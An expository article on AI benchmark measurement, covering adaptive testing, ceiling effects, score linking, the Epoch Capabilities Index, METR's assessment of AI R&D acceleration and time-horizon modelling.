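Health researchers have used adaptive questionnaires for years, and they face the same ceiling problem as AI evaluators. Many questionnaires ask whether people can do everyday things such as climb stairs. Healthy people can do all of them, so they all get the best possible score.

For *Measuring everyday functional competence using the Rasch assessment of everyday activity limitations* (2017), Oude Voshaar, ten Klooster and colleagues wrote a bank of 41 more demanding activities, such as digging the garden and helping to carry a sofa upstairs. They gave it to 1,128 adults representative of the Dutch population, along with the PF-10, a widely used fixed ten-item questionnaire. They then simulated adaptive tests from these answers.

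| Form | Share with the best possible score |
|---|---|
| PF-10 (fixed, 10 items) | 38.1% |
| 10 random items from the new bank | 18.7% |
| Adaptive, 5 items | 15.6% |
| Adaptive, 10 items | 13.1% |
| Adaptive, 15 items | 12.8% |
| All 41 items | 9.4% |

The adaptive form had about a third as many people at the ceiling as the PF-10, but most of this improvement came from the new items. Ten items drawn at random from the bank cut the share of people at the ceiling by 19.4 percentage points, and adaptive selection cut it by another 5.6. The new items also had five answer options, compared with three on the PF-10, which may have helped. The 5.6 points may slightly overstate the benefit of adaptive selection, since the researchers had calibrated the bank on the same answers.

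The last row of the table shows a limit of any adaptive test drawn from this bank. About 9% of respondents had no difficulty with any of the 41 activities, so no selection of them could separate these people. They were mostly men and averaged 39 years old, compared with 50 for everyone else. Oude Voshaar and colleagues suggest that measuring such people would require harder items, such as running 16 miles.

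A study of children with sickle cell disease shows how much an adaptive test depends on having harder items in its bank. Mason, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of CAT and short forms for PROMIS pain and physical health*, gave 90 children both adaptive and fixed versions of questionnaires from PROMIS, a large American collection of health measures. On mobility, 56.7% of the children had the top score on the fixed form, while 32.2% scored above that level on the adaptive form. The adaptive form often included an item about running a mile, which the fixed form did not. However, the adaptive form also averaged nine items, compared with four on the fixed form, so adaptivity alone does not explain the difference.

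On physical strength, 27.8% of the children scored at the ceiling of the fixed form. Nearly as many, 25.6%, scored above that ceiling on the adaptive form, but only slightly. The highest adaptive score was 54.6 and the highest fixed score was 54.3, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. The six strength questions that came up most often in the adaptive form were all on the fixed form too. The adaptive form seems to have had almost no harder questions, so its ceiling was practically the same.

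According to *Computerized-adaptive testing versus short forms for pediatric inflammatory bowel disease*, about as many children reported no symptoms on a four-item adaptive form as on a four-item fixed form. That number was lower only on adaptive forms with five or six items.

People with clear physical problems rarely reach the ceiling of an adaptive questionnaire. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement Information System Validation in Hip Arthroscopy* reports that 1.7% of hip surgery patients were at the ceiling of an adaptive form, compared with 2.4% to 5.4% on four fixed hip questionnaires. All of these shares are too small to be a problem. Gulledge and colleagues, in *PHO 2019 Conference Abstracts* (2019), studied 3,460 orthopaedic patients and found that 0.2% or fewer of those with knee or hip complaints were at either end of the scale. In the Dutch study, 13.1% of the whole sample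 reached the ceiling of the ten-item adaptive form, but only 1.1% of people with a rheumatic condition did.

The PROMIS researchers treat the top of an item bank as a limit on what the bank can measure. *Improved responsiveness and reduced sample size requirements of PROMIS physical function scales* identifies the lack of items on activities above the population average as the bank's most pressing gap. *The expansion and validation of a new upper extremity item bank* recommends that clinicians switch to a different bank once a patient reaches the ceiling of the arm and hand bank.

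### Following models through training

Developers test a model many times during training, using saved copies called checkpoints. An early checkpoint may be close to guessing and a late one quite capable, so a single fixed test suits few of them. Hofmann and colleagues built Fluid Benchmarking to test checkpoints across this range of ability.

They estimated item parameters from the results of 102 language models on a public leaderboard, separately for each of six benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag (a common-sense test that asks for the most plausible continuation of a text). They left out the six models they planned to test and close relatives of those models. The six had 2.8 to 65 billion parameters, and each contributed 61 to 94 checkpoints. Every checkpoint took all six benchmarks, giving 2,802 checkpoint-benchmark pairs.

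The researchers compared Fluid Benchmarking with two simpler methods. Both gave the models random items, but one counted the right answers and the other scored the answers with item response theory. Comparing all three methods shows how much of the benefit comes from the scoring and how much from choosing items adaptively. The first three columns below are for 100 items per benchmark.

| Measure | Random items, accuracy | Random items, ability score | Fluid Benchmarking | Full benchmark, accuracy |
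|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity: rank distance (lower is better) | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 9.1 |
| Variance: total variation (lower is better) | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 | 23.8 |
| Saturation: rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The measure of validity was how well a checkpoint's rank on one benchmark predicted its accuracy rank on another benchmark of the same skill. Most of the improvement came from the scoring, and adaptive selection added a smaller gain. By 500 items, the advantage of adaptive selection had almost vanished (8.3 compared with 8.4), as expected when both methods use a large share of the same items.

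The variance measure adds up all the rises and falls in a model's score from one checkpoint to the next, then divides by the net change over the whole run. A curve that climbs steadily scores close to 1. Most of the improvement on this measure came from adaptive selection. However, dividing by the net change makes the measure erratic when a model hardly improves, which is common for small models on MMLU. That may be why the full benchmarks had a worse average (23.8) than random samples of 500 items (10.2), even though more items should mean less noise. The direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size, since Fluid Benchmarking had the lowest variation on all six benchmarks and for all six models.

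To measure saturation, Hofmann and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between training time and score, which is 1 if every later checkpoint scores higher. In their clearest example, OLMo2-7B was tested on 500 HellaSwag items at each checkpoint. Its accuracy on random items levelled off over the last 30% of training, while its ability score on adaptively chosen items kept rising. Over the whole run, the correlation was 0.91 with random items and 0.99 with adaptive ones. Late in training, the model could solve most HellaSwag items, so a random sample contained relatively few that could still show an improvement, while the adaptive test selected those items.

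This is good evidence that adaptive selection can extend the useful life of a benchmark that still has some hard items left. But the correlation is a loose measure of saturation, because it also falls when scores are noisy or when a model stays near chance rather than near the ceiling. MMLU, on which small models can easily stay near chance, had the lowest or second-lowest correlation of the benchmarks under both random methods and Fluid Benchmarking.

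Adaptive selection also picked fewer mislabelled items. On average, 100 randomly chosen MMLU items included 0.75 that Gema and colleagues had found to be mislabelled, compared with 0.01 in 100 adaptively chosen items. Items with wrong answer keys tend to have low discrimination, and the information formula squares discrimination, so adaptive selection rarely picks them.

In one failed experiment, the researchers fitted a single ability score to all six benchmarks. Amber-6.7B then appeared to get better at TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, even as its accuracy on that test fell. The fit had given most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend. An adaptive test built on such a combined scale would have hidden the decline.

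### Whether item response theory adds noise

Hofmann and colleagues were partly responding to Madaan and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 of a "false promise of item response theory" for language models. Madaan and colleagues found that shortened benchmarks could make scores vary more between training runs that differed only in random seed. A developer who uses a noisier test to choose between two training methods may pick the worse one.

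The new results support part of this criticism. tinyBenchmarks, a fixed 100-item selection that relies on item response theory, had a total variation of 30.5, compared with 19.8 for 100 random items scored by accuracy. Even with random items, switching from accuracy to an ability score increased the variation on three of the six benchmarks. On HellaSwag, it rose from 3.8 to 12.0.

Choosing the items adaptively lowered the HellaSwag figure to 2.0. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the earlier methods were noisy because they gave every model the same items, not because of the theory itself. Their comparison supports this well, since it kept the scoring method the same and changed only the choice of items. Anyone who adopts the scoring without the adaptive selection may therefore end up with a noisier test than before.

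Hofmann and colleagues measured fluctuations between checkpoints of one training run, while the original complaint concerned differences between runs with different seeds. An adaptive test that reduces one kind of noise should also reduce the other, because both partly reflect the choice of items. Confirming this would require training the same model several times with different seeds and giving every copy the adaptive test.

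### How many items an adaptive test saves

Li and colleagues tested ATLAS on about 390 to 520 finished models per benchmark. They treated the ability estimated from all the items in the bank as the true value and measured how far the shorter tests' estimates were from it on average. They also used each ability estimate to predict the model's accuracy on the whole bank. The table compares the strictest version of ATLAS, with a target standard error of 0.1, with a test of 100 random items.

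| Benchmark | Items in the bank | Items ATLAS used | Ability error, ATLAS | Ability error, random | Accuracy error, ATLAS (points) | Accuracy error, random (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
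| ARC | 839 | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

ATLAS used between 89% and 99% fewer items than the full bank. Much of that saving comes from running a shorter test, so the comparison with random items is more informative. On ARC, a set of school science questions, ATLAS had less than half the ability error of the random test, with slightly fewer items. On GSM8K, it only matched the random test, though with 30 fewer items, and a fixed selection of 249 items had a clearly lower error of 0.096. If only a model's percentage score is needed, 100 random items did better than ATLAS on three of the five benchmarks.

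The reported precision also looks too optimistic. If the standard error were 0.1, the average error would be about 0.08. ATLAS came close to this on ARC and beat it on TruthfulQA, but its errors on the other three benchmarks were nearly twice as large. One likely cause is that ATLAS, unlike a fixed random test, tends to select items whose discrimination was overestimated during calibration, because they seem more informative than they are.

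The HellaSwag result depends on unusually discriminating items. To reach a standard error of 0.1 in 41 items, each item must supply about 2.4 units of information on average, which requires a discrimination above 3 even when item difficulty exactly matches the model's ability. Such items quickly become less informative as models improve.

Zheng and colleagues report even larger savings. Their adaptive test used 37 of the bank's 2,815 items on average and cut the time per model from almost seven hours to about eight minutes. They also ran a simulation to separate the benefit of adaptivity from that of stopping early. The adaptive test needed 58 items to reach a standard error of 0.316, and a random one needed 89. Stopping early would therefore have saved about 97% of the items even with random selection, and adaptivity raised this to 98%. Adaptivity added little because most of the questions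 were about equally hard.

The study reports that the adaptive test ranked all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full bank, which is hard to believe. Five of the models had full-bank abilities between 0.93 and 0.98, and an adaptive test with a standard error near 0.3 would put those five in the right order only about 1% of the time. Some individual results are also odd. For example, Qwen2.5-3B got 62.5% of its items right and Qwen2.5-7B got 43.5%, yet the 7B model received the higher ability estimate. Differences in difficulty between such similar items could hardly explain this. The reported correlation of 0.988 between adaptive and full-bank abilities therefore also needs an independent check. A separate comparison with 141 open-ended medical questions gave a more believable correlation of 0.83 across the 34 models still available.

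### Where the item bank runs out

Adaptive selection finds the hardest useful items in a bank, but it cannot add harder ones. If items have a discrimination of 1.5, 20 items matched to a model's ability are enough to estimate that ability with a standard error of 0.3. For a model whose ability is two units above the hardest items, the same precision would take 110 items at that top difficulty, and most banks have only a handful.

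The medical study shows a clear ceiling, although Zheng and colleagues do not call it one. They derived the difficulties of the questions in their bank from medical students' answers, and these run from −1.11 to 1.44. On the full bank, 14 of the 38 models had abilities above 1.44, so even the hardest question was too easy for them. OpenAI's o1 had the highest ability, 2.25. Its adaptive test ran to 73 items, three times as many as for models of average ability, and it still got 90% of them right, almost the same as its 91% on the full bank. On a well-matched test, it would have got about 50% right. All these models are well behind the current frontier.

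Calibrating the bank on AI models creates a different problem, because response data cannot rank the items that no calibration model solved. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that a model stronger than all 102 of their calibration models will quickly reach those items. If it solves half of them, the test can show that it is better than the calibration models, but not by how much. The choice of the next item also becomes close to arbitrary.

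When building ATLAS, Li and colleagues removed every item whose answers hardly varied between the thousands of calibration models, including any item that no model solved. This makes the remaining items' parameters more reliable, but it also removes the items most likely to be useful for testing the next generation of models.

Neither study tested what happens when a model leaves the calibrated range. The models in the Fluid experiments were partway through training and far below the frontier, so the HellaSwag result shows that adaptive selection can recover information from an existing bank, but not how it would perform at the top of the bank's range. Li and colleagues came closer by calibrating ARC on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and testing 322 later ones. The average error in estimated ability rose by 31% to 50%, depending on the stopping rule. Holding out a whole family of 321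 models, regardless of date, changed the error much less. The later models were probably not far beyond the earlier ones, so a larger jump in capability could increase the error more.

Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the item parameters regularly with results from new models. This helps once several strong models have taken the hard items, but a new frontier model may be the only one at its level, and evaluators cannot tell from one model's answers whether an item it solved was easy for it or barely within its reach. Health researchers have the same problem measuring very fit people. *Development and assessment of floor and ceiling items* argues that physical function questionnaires need both new items at the extremes and people at the extremes to validate them. Programs that generate items to a target difficulty can supply the items, but evaluators still need evidence that the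 items are as hard as intended before there is a model strong enough to test them on.

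## Linking scores across tests and years

Test makers eventually have to replace old items and then need a way to compare scores from before and after the change. Linking does this by putting scores from different tests on one scale. It only works if the tests share some items or some test takers.

### How exam boards keep a scale

Suppose a school system gives one mathematics test in 2024 and another in 2025, with ten items in common. Analysts fit a response model to each year's answers separately, setting zero at the average ability of that year's pupils, so the two scales don't match. If the shared items have an average difficulty of 0.2 on the 2024 scale and −0.1 on the 2025 scale, they look easier in 2025 because that year's pupils are better on average. Analysts add 0.3 to every 2025 ability and difficulty to put them on the 2024 scale.

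The scales may also differ in their units, in which case the conversion needs a multiplier:

θ(old scale) = *A* × θ(new scale) + *B*

One common method is to set *A* to the standard deviation of the shared items' difficulties on the old scale, divided by their standard deviation on the new one. *B* is then chosen so that the average difficulties match.

This assumes that the shared items are as hard in 2025 as they were in 2024. If one of them has leaked or become a classroom favourite, its difficulty has drifted. Analysts look for drift by comparing how much each item's difficulty has shifted. If nine items shift by 0.3 and one by 1.3, keeping the odd one would raise the average shift, *B*, from 0.3 to 0.4 and overstate every 2025 pupil's score by 0.1 units.

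Even sound items give slightly different conversions, so the result depends on which items the two tests share. The uncertainty this causes is called the linking error. If the ten items' shifts have a standard deviation of 0.3, the linking error is 0.3/√10, or just under 0.1 units. Sharing more items reduces this error, which stays the same however many pupils take the tests.

Linking errors can be large enough to hide real trends. The OECD estimated the linking error between the 2012 and 2015 reading tests in PISA, its international test of 15-year-olds, at about 5.25 points, on a scale whose standard deviation was originally 100. A change in a country's average therefore had to exceed 10 points to be statistically significant, even if the country had tested every pupil.

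Analysts can also link two tests that have no items in common by giving both to the same people. People tire and learn during the first test, so half usually take the tests in the opposite order. AI models are better suited to this design, because a model with fixed weights does not learn from one session to the next and can take a new test years later.

With either design, analysts can use joint calibration, which means fitting one model to all the answers at once and leaving blanks for items a person never saw. This avoids separate conversions, but every new batch of data can change the old estimates unless analysts hold them fixed.

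School systems also link tests for different ages. The test for eight-year-olds shares items with the test for nine-year-olds, which shares other items with the next one, and so on. Analysts can use the resulting vertical scale to measure a child's growth over many years. If each link has an independent error of 0.1 units, the six links between ages 8 and 14 have a combined error of about 0.24. A more basic problem is that the younger children are doing arithmetic and the older ones algebra, so a unit of growth may not mean the same thing at both ends of the scale. AI benchmarks have a similar range, from school word problems to research mathematics.

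### One model that took both tests

Suppose a model scores 88% on an old benchmark and 27% on a new one, and that scores on both rise with ability along logistic curves of the same slope. The natural logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), converts each score *p* to logits, giving 1.99 for the old benchmark and −0.99 for the new one. Since the model's ability is the same in both cases, the new benchmark must be about 3 logits harder.

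A later model scores 73% on the new benchmark, or 0.99 logits. Adding the 3-logit gap gives about 4 logits on the old benchmark, which corresponds to a score of 98%. The later model is therefore 2 logits more able than the first. This raises the score by 46 percentage points on the new benchmark but by only 10 on the old one, where the score is now so near the ceiling that small errors matter a great deal. The difference between 97% and 99% is 1.1 logits, more than half of the 2-logit improvement. If the old benchmark had as many flawed items as MMLU, a score of 98% might not be possible.

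The table adds a third model that is better than the second by the same amount.

| Model | New benchmark | Old benchmark (predicted for the later models) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 27% | 88% |
| Second, 2 logits better | 73% | 98% |
| Third, 2 logits better again | 95% | 99.7% |

Real models provide links like this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists GPT-5 mini at 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for a high-school competition. The same model scored 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of mathematics problems. If the two tests had equal slopes, FrontierMath would be 2.7 logits harder than OTIS Mock AIME.

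Sampling error is fairly minor for such a link. With 500 items in each benchmark, the standard error of the 3-logit gap in the example is about 0.17. Contamination could cause a larger error. Suppose the first model would have scored 82% on the old benchmark had it never seen any of the items. The true gap is then 2.5 logits, and the link overestimates newer models tested only on the new benchmark by half a logit relative to older models tested only on the old one.

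One shared model is also not enough to tell whether the slopes are equal. If the old benchmark's curve were half as steep as the new one's, the second model's predicted score on the old benchmark would be 95% instead of 98%. Estimating a slope requires at least two shared models of different ability.

### From one link to a capability index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines many such links in a joint calibration. The data are 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, which use consistent setups, and others from outside sources whose setups vary. The researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

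They used the two-parameter curve from item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of an item:

score(*m*, *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

Here C_m is the capability of model *m*, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A benchmark whose tasks vary widely in difficulty has a shallow slope. The software searches for the values that minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. It does not use release dates or computing power, so the method does not presuppose any trend over time.

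The researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1, which fixed the scale's zero and unit. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 index points, and 0.55 units a year equals about 13 points a year.

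Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses two benchmarks of equal difficulty to show why slopes matter.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at index 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at index 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

If the best models gain 14 points a year on the index, they will go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI in about 11 months but will need two and a half years to do so on WeirdML. An index that includes both steep benchmarks like ARC-AGI and shallow ones like WeirdML can measure small differences and still cover a long period.

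For the paper, the researchers estimated uncertainty by moving one model's capability away from its best-fitting value until the fit became 5% worse. They used that distance as an error bar, which shows how sensitive the fit is but doesn't give a probability that the true value lies inside the bar. For the current index, Epoch AI uses Bayesian estimation, which starts from broad assumptions and produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. It publishes the average and a 90% interval. Each benchmark has its own noise level, and the assumed noise shrinks as expected scores approach 0% or 100%. A model needs at least four normalised scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

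Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals, because their values are fixed by convention. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two, so models far from both usually have wide intervals. In Epoch AI's score table from summer 2026, the interval is 2 points wide for GPT-5.1, 6 points for Claude Fable 5 and 18 points for LLaMA-7B, an early open-weight model.

### The faster rise since 2024

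The index's best-known result is that AI progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the top score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. A separate analysis puts the trend at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

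The earlier speed is less certain than the later one. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126.2 in the summer table, with an interval from 120.8 to 130.1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the lead 15 months later at 130. The top score would have risen by about 7 points a year between them if GPT-4's true value were at the bottom of its interval, and not at all if it were at the top. Even 7 points a year is only about half the later speed, so it is less certain how large the acceleration was than whether it happened. Epoch AI advises particular caution about estimates for models from before 2023.

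Epoch AI also checked for an acceleration on four measures, including METR's estimates of how long a task models can complete, and reported a clear speed-up on several of them. It warned that the result may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check, and said it would like to add more benchmarks from outside programming and mathematics. The agreement between measures is weaker evidence of an acceleration than it looks, because they all depend heavily on the kinds of task that reasoning training improves most.

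### Anthropic's index and METR's assessment

Anthropic fits the same kind of statistical model to its own data. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an outside summary of the method, Anthropic's version covers about 300 AI models and uses mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores cannot be compared with the public ones. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that it contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics influences the top of Epoch AI's index more.

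METR used Anthropic's index to investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

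Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It said that training too closely to benchmarks, or Anthropic's relatively slow earlier growth, could have inflated this estimate. METR also estimated that AI's own contribution to research might account for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence.

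Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because the published index is only part of METR's case. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended on redacted information.

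Unreleased models also affect the result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Including them makes sense because a company may use its best model internally for some time before releasing it, but nobody outside the company can run those models to check their scores.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests a less dramatic explanation. On the public index, the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their progress also roughly doubled in speed. Each company seems to have sped up once, and Anthropic may have done so later because it benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did.

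The public scores are consistent with a late acceleration at Anthropic, but the evidence depends heavily on one model. Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose by 22.4 points a year, 1.7 times as fast, until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the second period ends instead with Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days before Fable 5, the rate is 16.4 points a year, 1.3 times that of the first period.

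*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart and offers an alternative reading. A one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the points quite well. METR had argued against a jump with no change in growth rate, but this reading includes both a jump and faster growth.

The explanations lead to different forecasts. A new training method or a larger model might give a single boost, whereas AI systems that speed up research could continue to accelerate progress. Linking the scores more accurately would give a better estimate of the acceleration but would not identify its cause. That requires evidence about how the research was done. METR saw evidence of this kind but could not publish most of it.

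### Few models connect old benchmarks to new ones

A model tested on two benchmarks is most useful for linking them when it scores well away from 0% and 100% on both. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1 and one is 3 logits harder than the other, only models within a range of 1.4 logits score between 10% and 90% on both. If the gap is more than 4.4 logits, no model does. The two benchmarks can then be linked only through others of intermediate difficulty, and errors accumulate with each link, as they do on a vertical scale for schools.

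New benchmarks are especially hard to place on a common scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, because few models have done well on them. With a slope of 1, a model 4 logits below a benchmark's difficulty should score 1.8%, and one 5 logits below should score 0.7%. A few lucky answers or faulty items can hide that difference, so low scores give only an imprecise estimate of difficulty.

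Epoch AI partly solved the problem by adding older benchmarks to increase the overlap between generations of models. Evaluators could increase it further by running old open-weight models on new benchmarks and new models on old ones. Scores near 0% or 100% would still provide little information, so the most useful additions are benchmarks of intermediate difficulty and models that get mid-range scores on both old and new benchmarks.

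### Whole benchmarks instead of items

Exam boards can drop a shared question if its difficulty has changed between tests. The Epoch index is calculated only from each benchmark's total score, so it can't be used to identify which questions have leaked or have wrong answer keys. A benchmark that has become easier through contamination looks much like one on which all the models have improved.

Total scores also need not follow a logistic curve, even if every item does. For example, a benchmark might have half its items at difficulty 0 and half at difficulty 6, all with a discrimination of 1. As a model's ability rises from −1.5 to 1.5, its score increases by 32 percentage points. From 1.5 to 4.5, the score increases by only 17 points, because the model already gets most of the easy items right and still gets most of the hard ones wrong. Someone who assumed a single logistic curve would mistake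 this smaller gain for slower progress in ability.

The curve fits most well-covered benchmarks reasonably well. Ho and colleagues report that the predicted scores explain, on average, 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures come from scores used in the fit, so they are weaker evidence than accurate predictions of held-back scores would be. A stronger, practical reason to use total scores is that developers routinely publish them and much less often publish answers to individual items, so an item-level index would cover far fewer models and years.

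### Old scores that move

Joint calibration re-estimates everything, so a model's score can change even if nobody retests it. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* says these shifts may be slight. Comparing Epoch AI's summer 2026 table with an earlier one, whose newest models are from December 2025, shows how large the shifts have been.

| Model | Earlier score | Earlier interval | Later score | Change |
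|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 | 153.1 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 149.0 to 157.0 | 153.3 | +1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140.5 | 136.0 to 142.2 | 143.0 | +2.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 | 126.2 | +0.4 |
| Llama 3-70B | 119.1 | 94.0 to 125.1 | 122.6 | +3.4 |
| LLaMA-7B | 91.4 | 65.6 to 100.6 | 96.0 | +4.5 |
| Dolly 2.0-12b | 81.9 | 51.0 to 94.8 | 88.8 | +6.9 |

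New scores for the same models and changes in the method may explain part of these shifts. Most of the later values in the table fall within the earlier intervals, which suggests that the intervals were wide enough to reflect the uncertainty. The shifts can still change the order of models with close scores. Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the earlier table and slightly behind it in the later one.

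The largest changes in this group are among weak early models, far below both fixed points. The gap between LLaMA-7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shrank by 12%, enough to noticeably change a graph of progress among small models. GPT-4's score hardly changed, so the trend at the frontier is less affected.

Exam boards avoid this problem by fixing old item parameters before they add new items. Epoch AI could do the same, but early mistakes would then stay in the scale. Keeping dated editions is a better compromise for an index that is still being refined, because anyone who quotes a score can name the edition. Comparisons over time should use scores from a single edition.

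### One number for uneven abilities

The index assumes that a single capability explains performance on every benchmark, but models from different companies have different strengths. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

These differences can reverse a ranking. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index by 166 to 164 but trailed it in software engineering by 164 to 167. The overall score would mislead a company that wants a coding model.

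To make specialisation visible, Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A mathematics score of 170 means a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with an overall score of 170. Each of these indices has fewer benchmarks than the overall index, and therefore less data. Epoch AI requires at least two scores between 5% and 95% in a subject, which is few for a precise estimate.

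Ho and colleagues defend the single number as the simplest model worth trying, and it predicts METR's measure of task length better than most individual benchmarks do. This supports using it to track broad trends, but a 2-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another, especially when the intervals for leading models are about 6 points wide.

### Benchmarks chosen because they still separate models

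Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Excluding saturated benchmarks is sensible, but it means AI progress influences which tasks researchers use to measure it.

Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the choice of benchmarks could explain the 2024 acceleration, both on the index and in METR's results. Suppose test makers mostly write new benchmarks in areas where models have recently started to improve, such as difficult mathematics and coding. Newer models would then be tested mainly on what they do best, and tasks with slow progress would get less attention. The index could show faster growth even if the average improvement across all useful tasks had stayed the same.

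Using several measures does not fully answer this objection, because they may all share the same bias. A better test would be to choose a broad set of task types in advance, write items at several levels of difficulty for each, and keep the proportions fixed as models improve. If the acceleration still appeared, the choice of benchmarks would be a much less likely explanation.

The index also depends on which scores it includes. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only flattering results, so it also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards. These additional scores help counter selective reporting, but they don't correct for developers training models specifically for well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index would understate how far those models are behind proprietary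 ones.

Even a perfectly linked scale would not show what a given score means for practical work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

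## Anchoring difficulty to something outside the test

A 10-point gain on the Epoch index doesn't show what a model can now do. Evaluators can make a scale more meaningful by basing each item's difficulty on a measurement that doesn't depend on AI models' answers, such as how long the item takes a skilled person.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) call this capability anchoring in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They cite an older example from education, the Lexile Framework, which ties reading ability to the difficulty of texts.

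Unlike response data, an outside anchor can also assign a difficulty to tasks that no model has solved, and existing difficulties don't change when researchers test new models. But evaluators have to show that the anchor tracks how hard tasks are for AI models. The best-known anchored scale in AI is METR's time horizon, which measures difficulty by how long tasks take humans.

### The time horizon as a response model

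METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether each attempt succeeded. If a task takes a human expert time *t*, the predicted chance that a model succeeds is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

This is the two-parameter item curve with log₂ *t* as the difficulty and log₂ *h* as the ability. The human times fix the difficulties, so the analyst only has to estimate the model's ability and the slope β. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon.

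Because the formula uses logarithms, every doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by β. The table shows predictions for a model with an 8-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling.

| Human time for the task | Doublings from the horizon | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 below | 92% |
| 2 hours | 2 below | 77% |
| 8 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 32 hours | 2 above | 23% |
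| 128 hours | 4 above | 8% |

METR also reports an 80% horizon. At 80%, the log-odds are 1.39, so the task must be 1.39/0.6, or 2.3, doublings shorter than 8 hours, which is about 1.6 hours. By the same calculation, the 99% horizon would be less than two and a half minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

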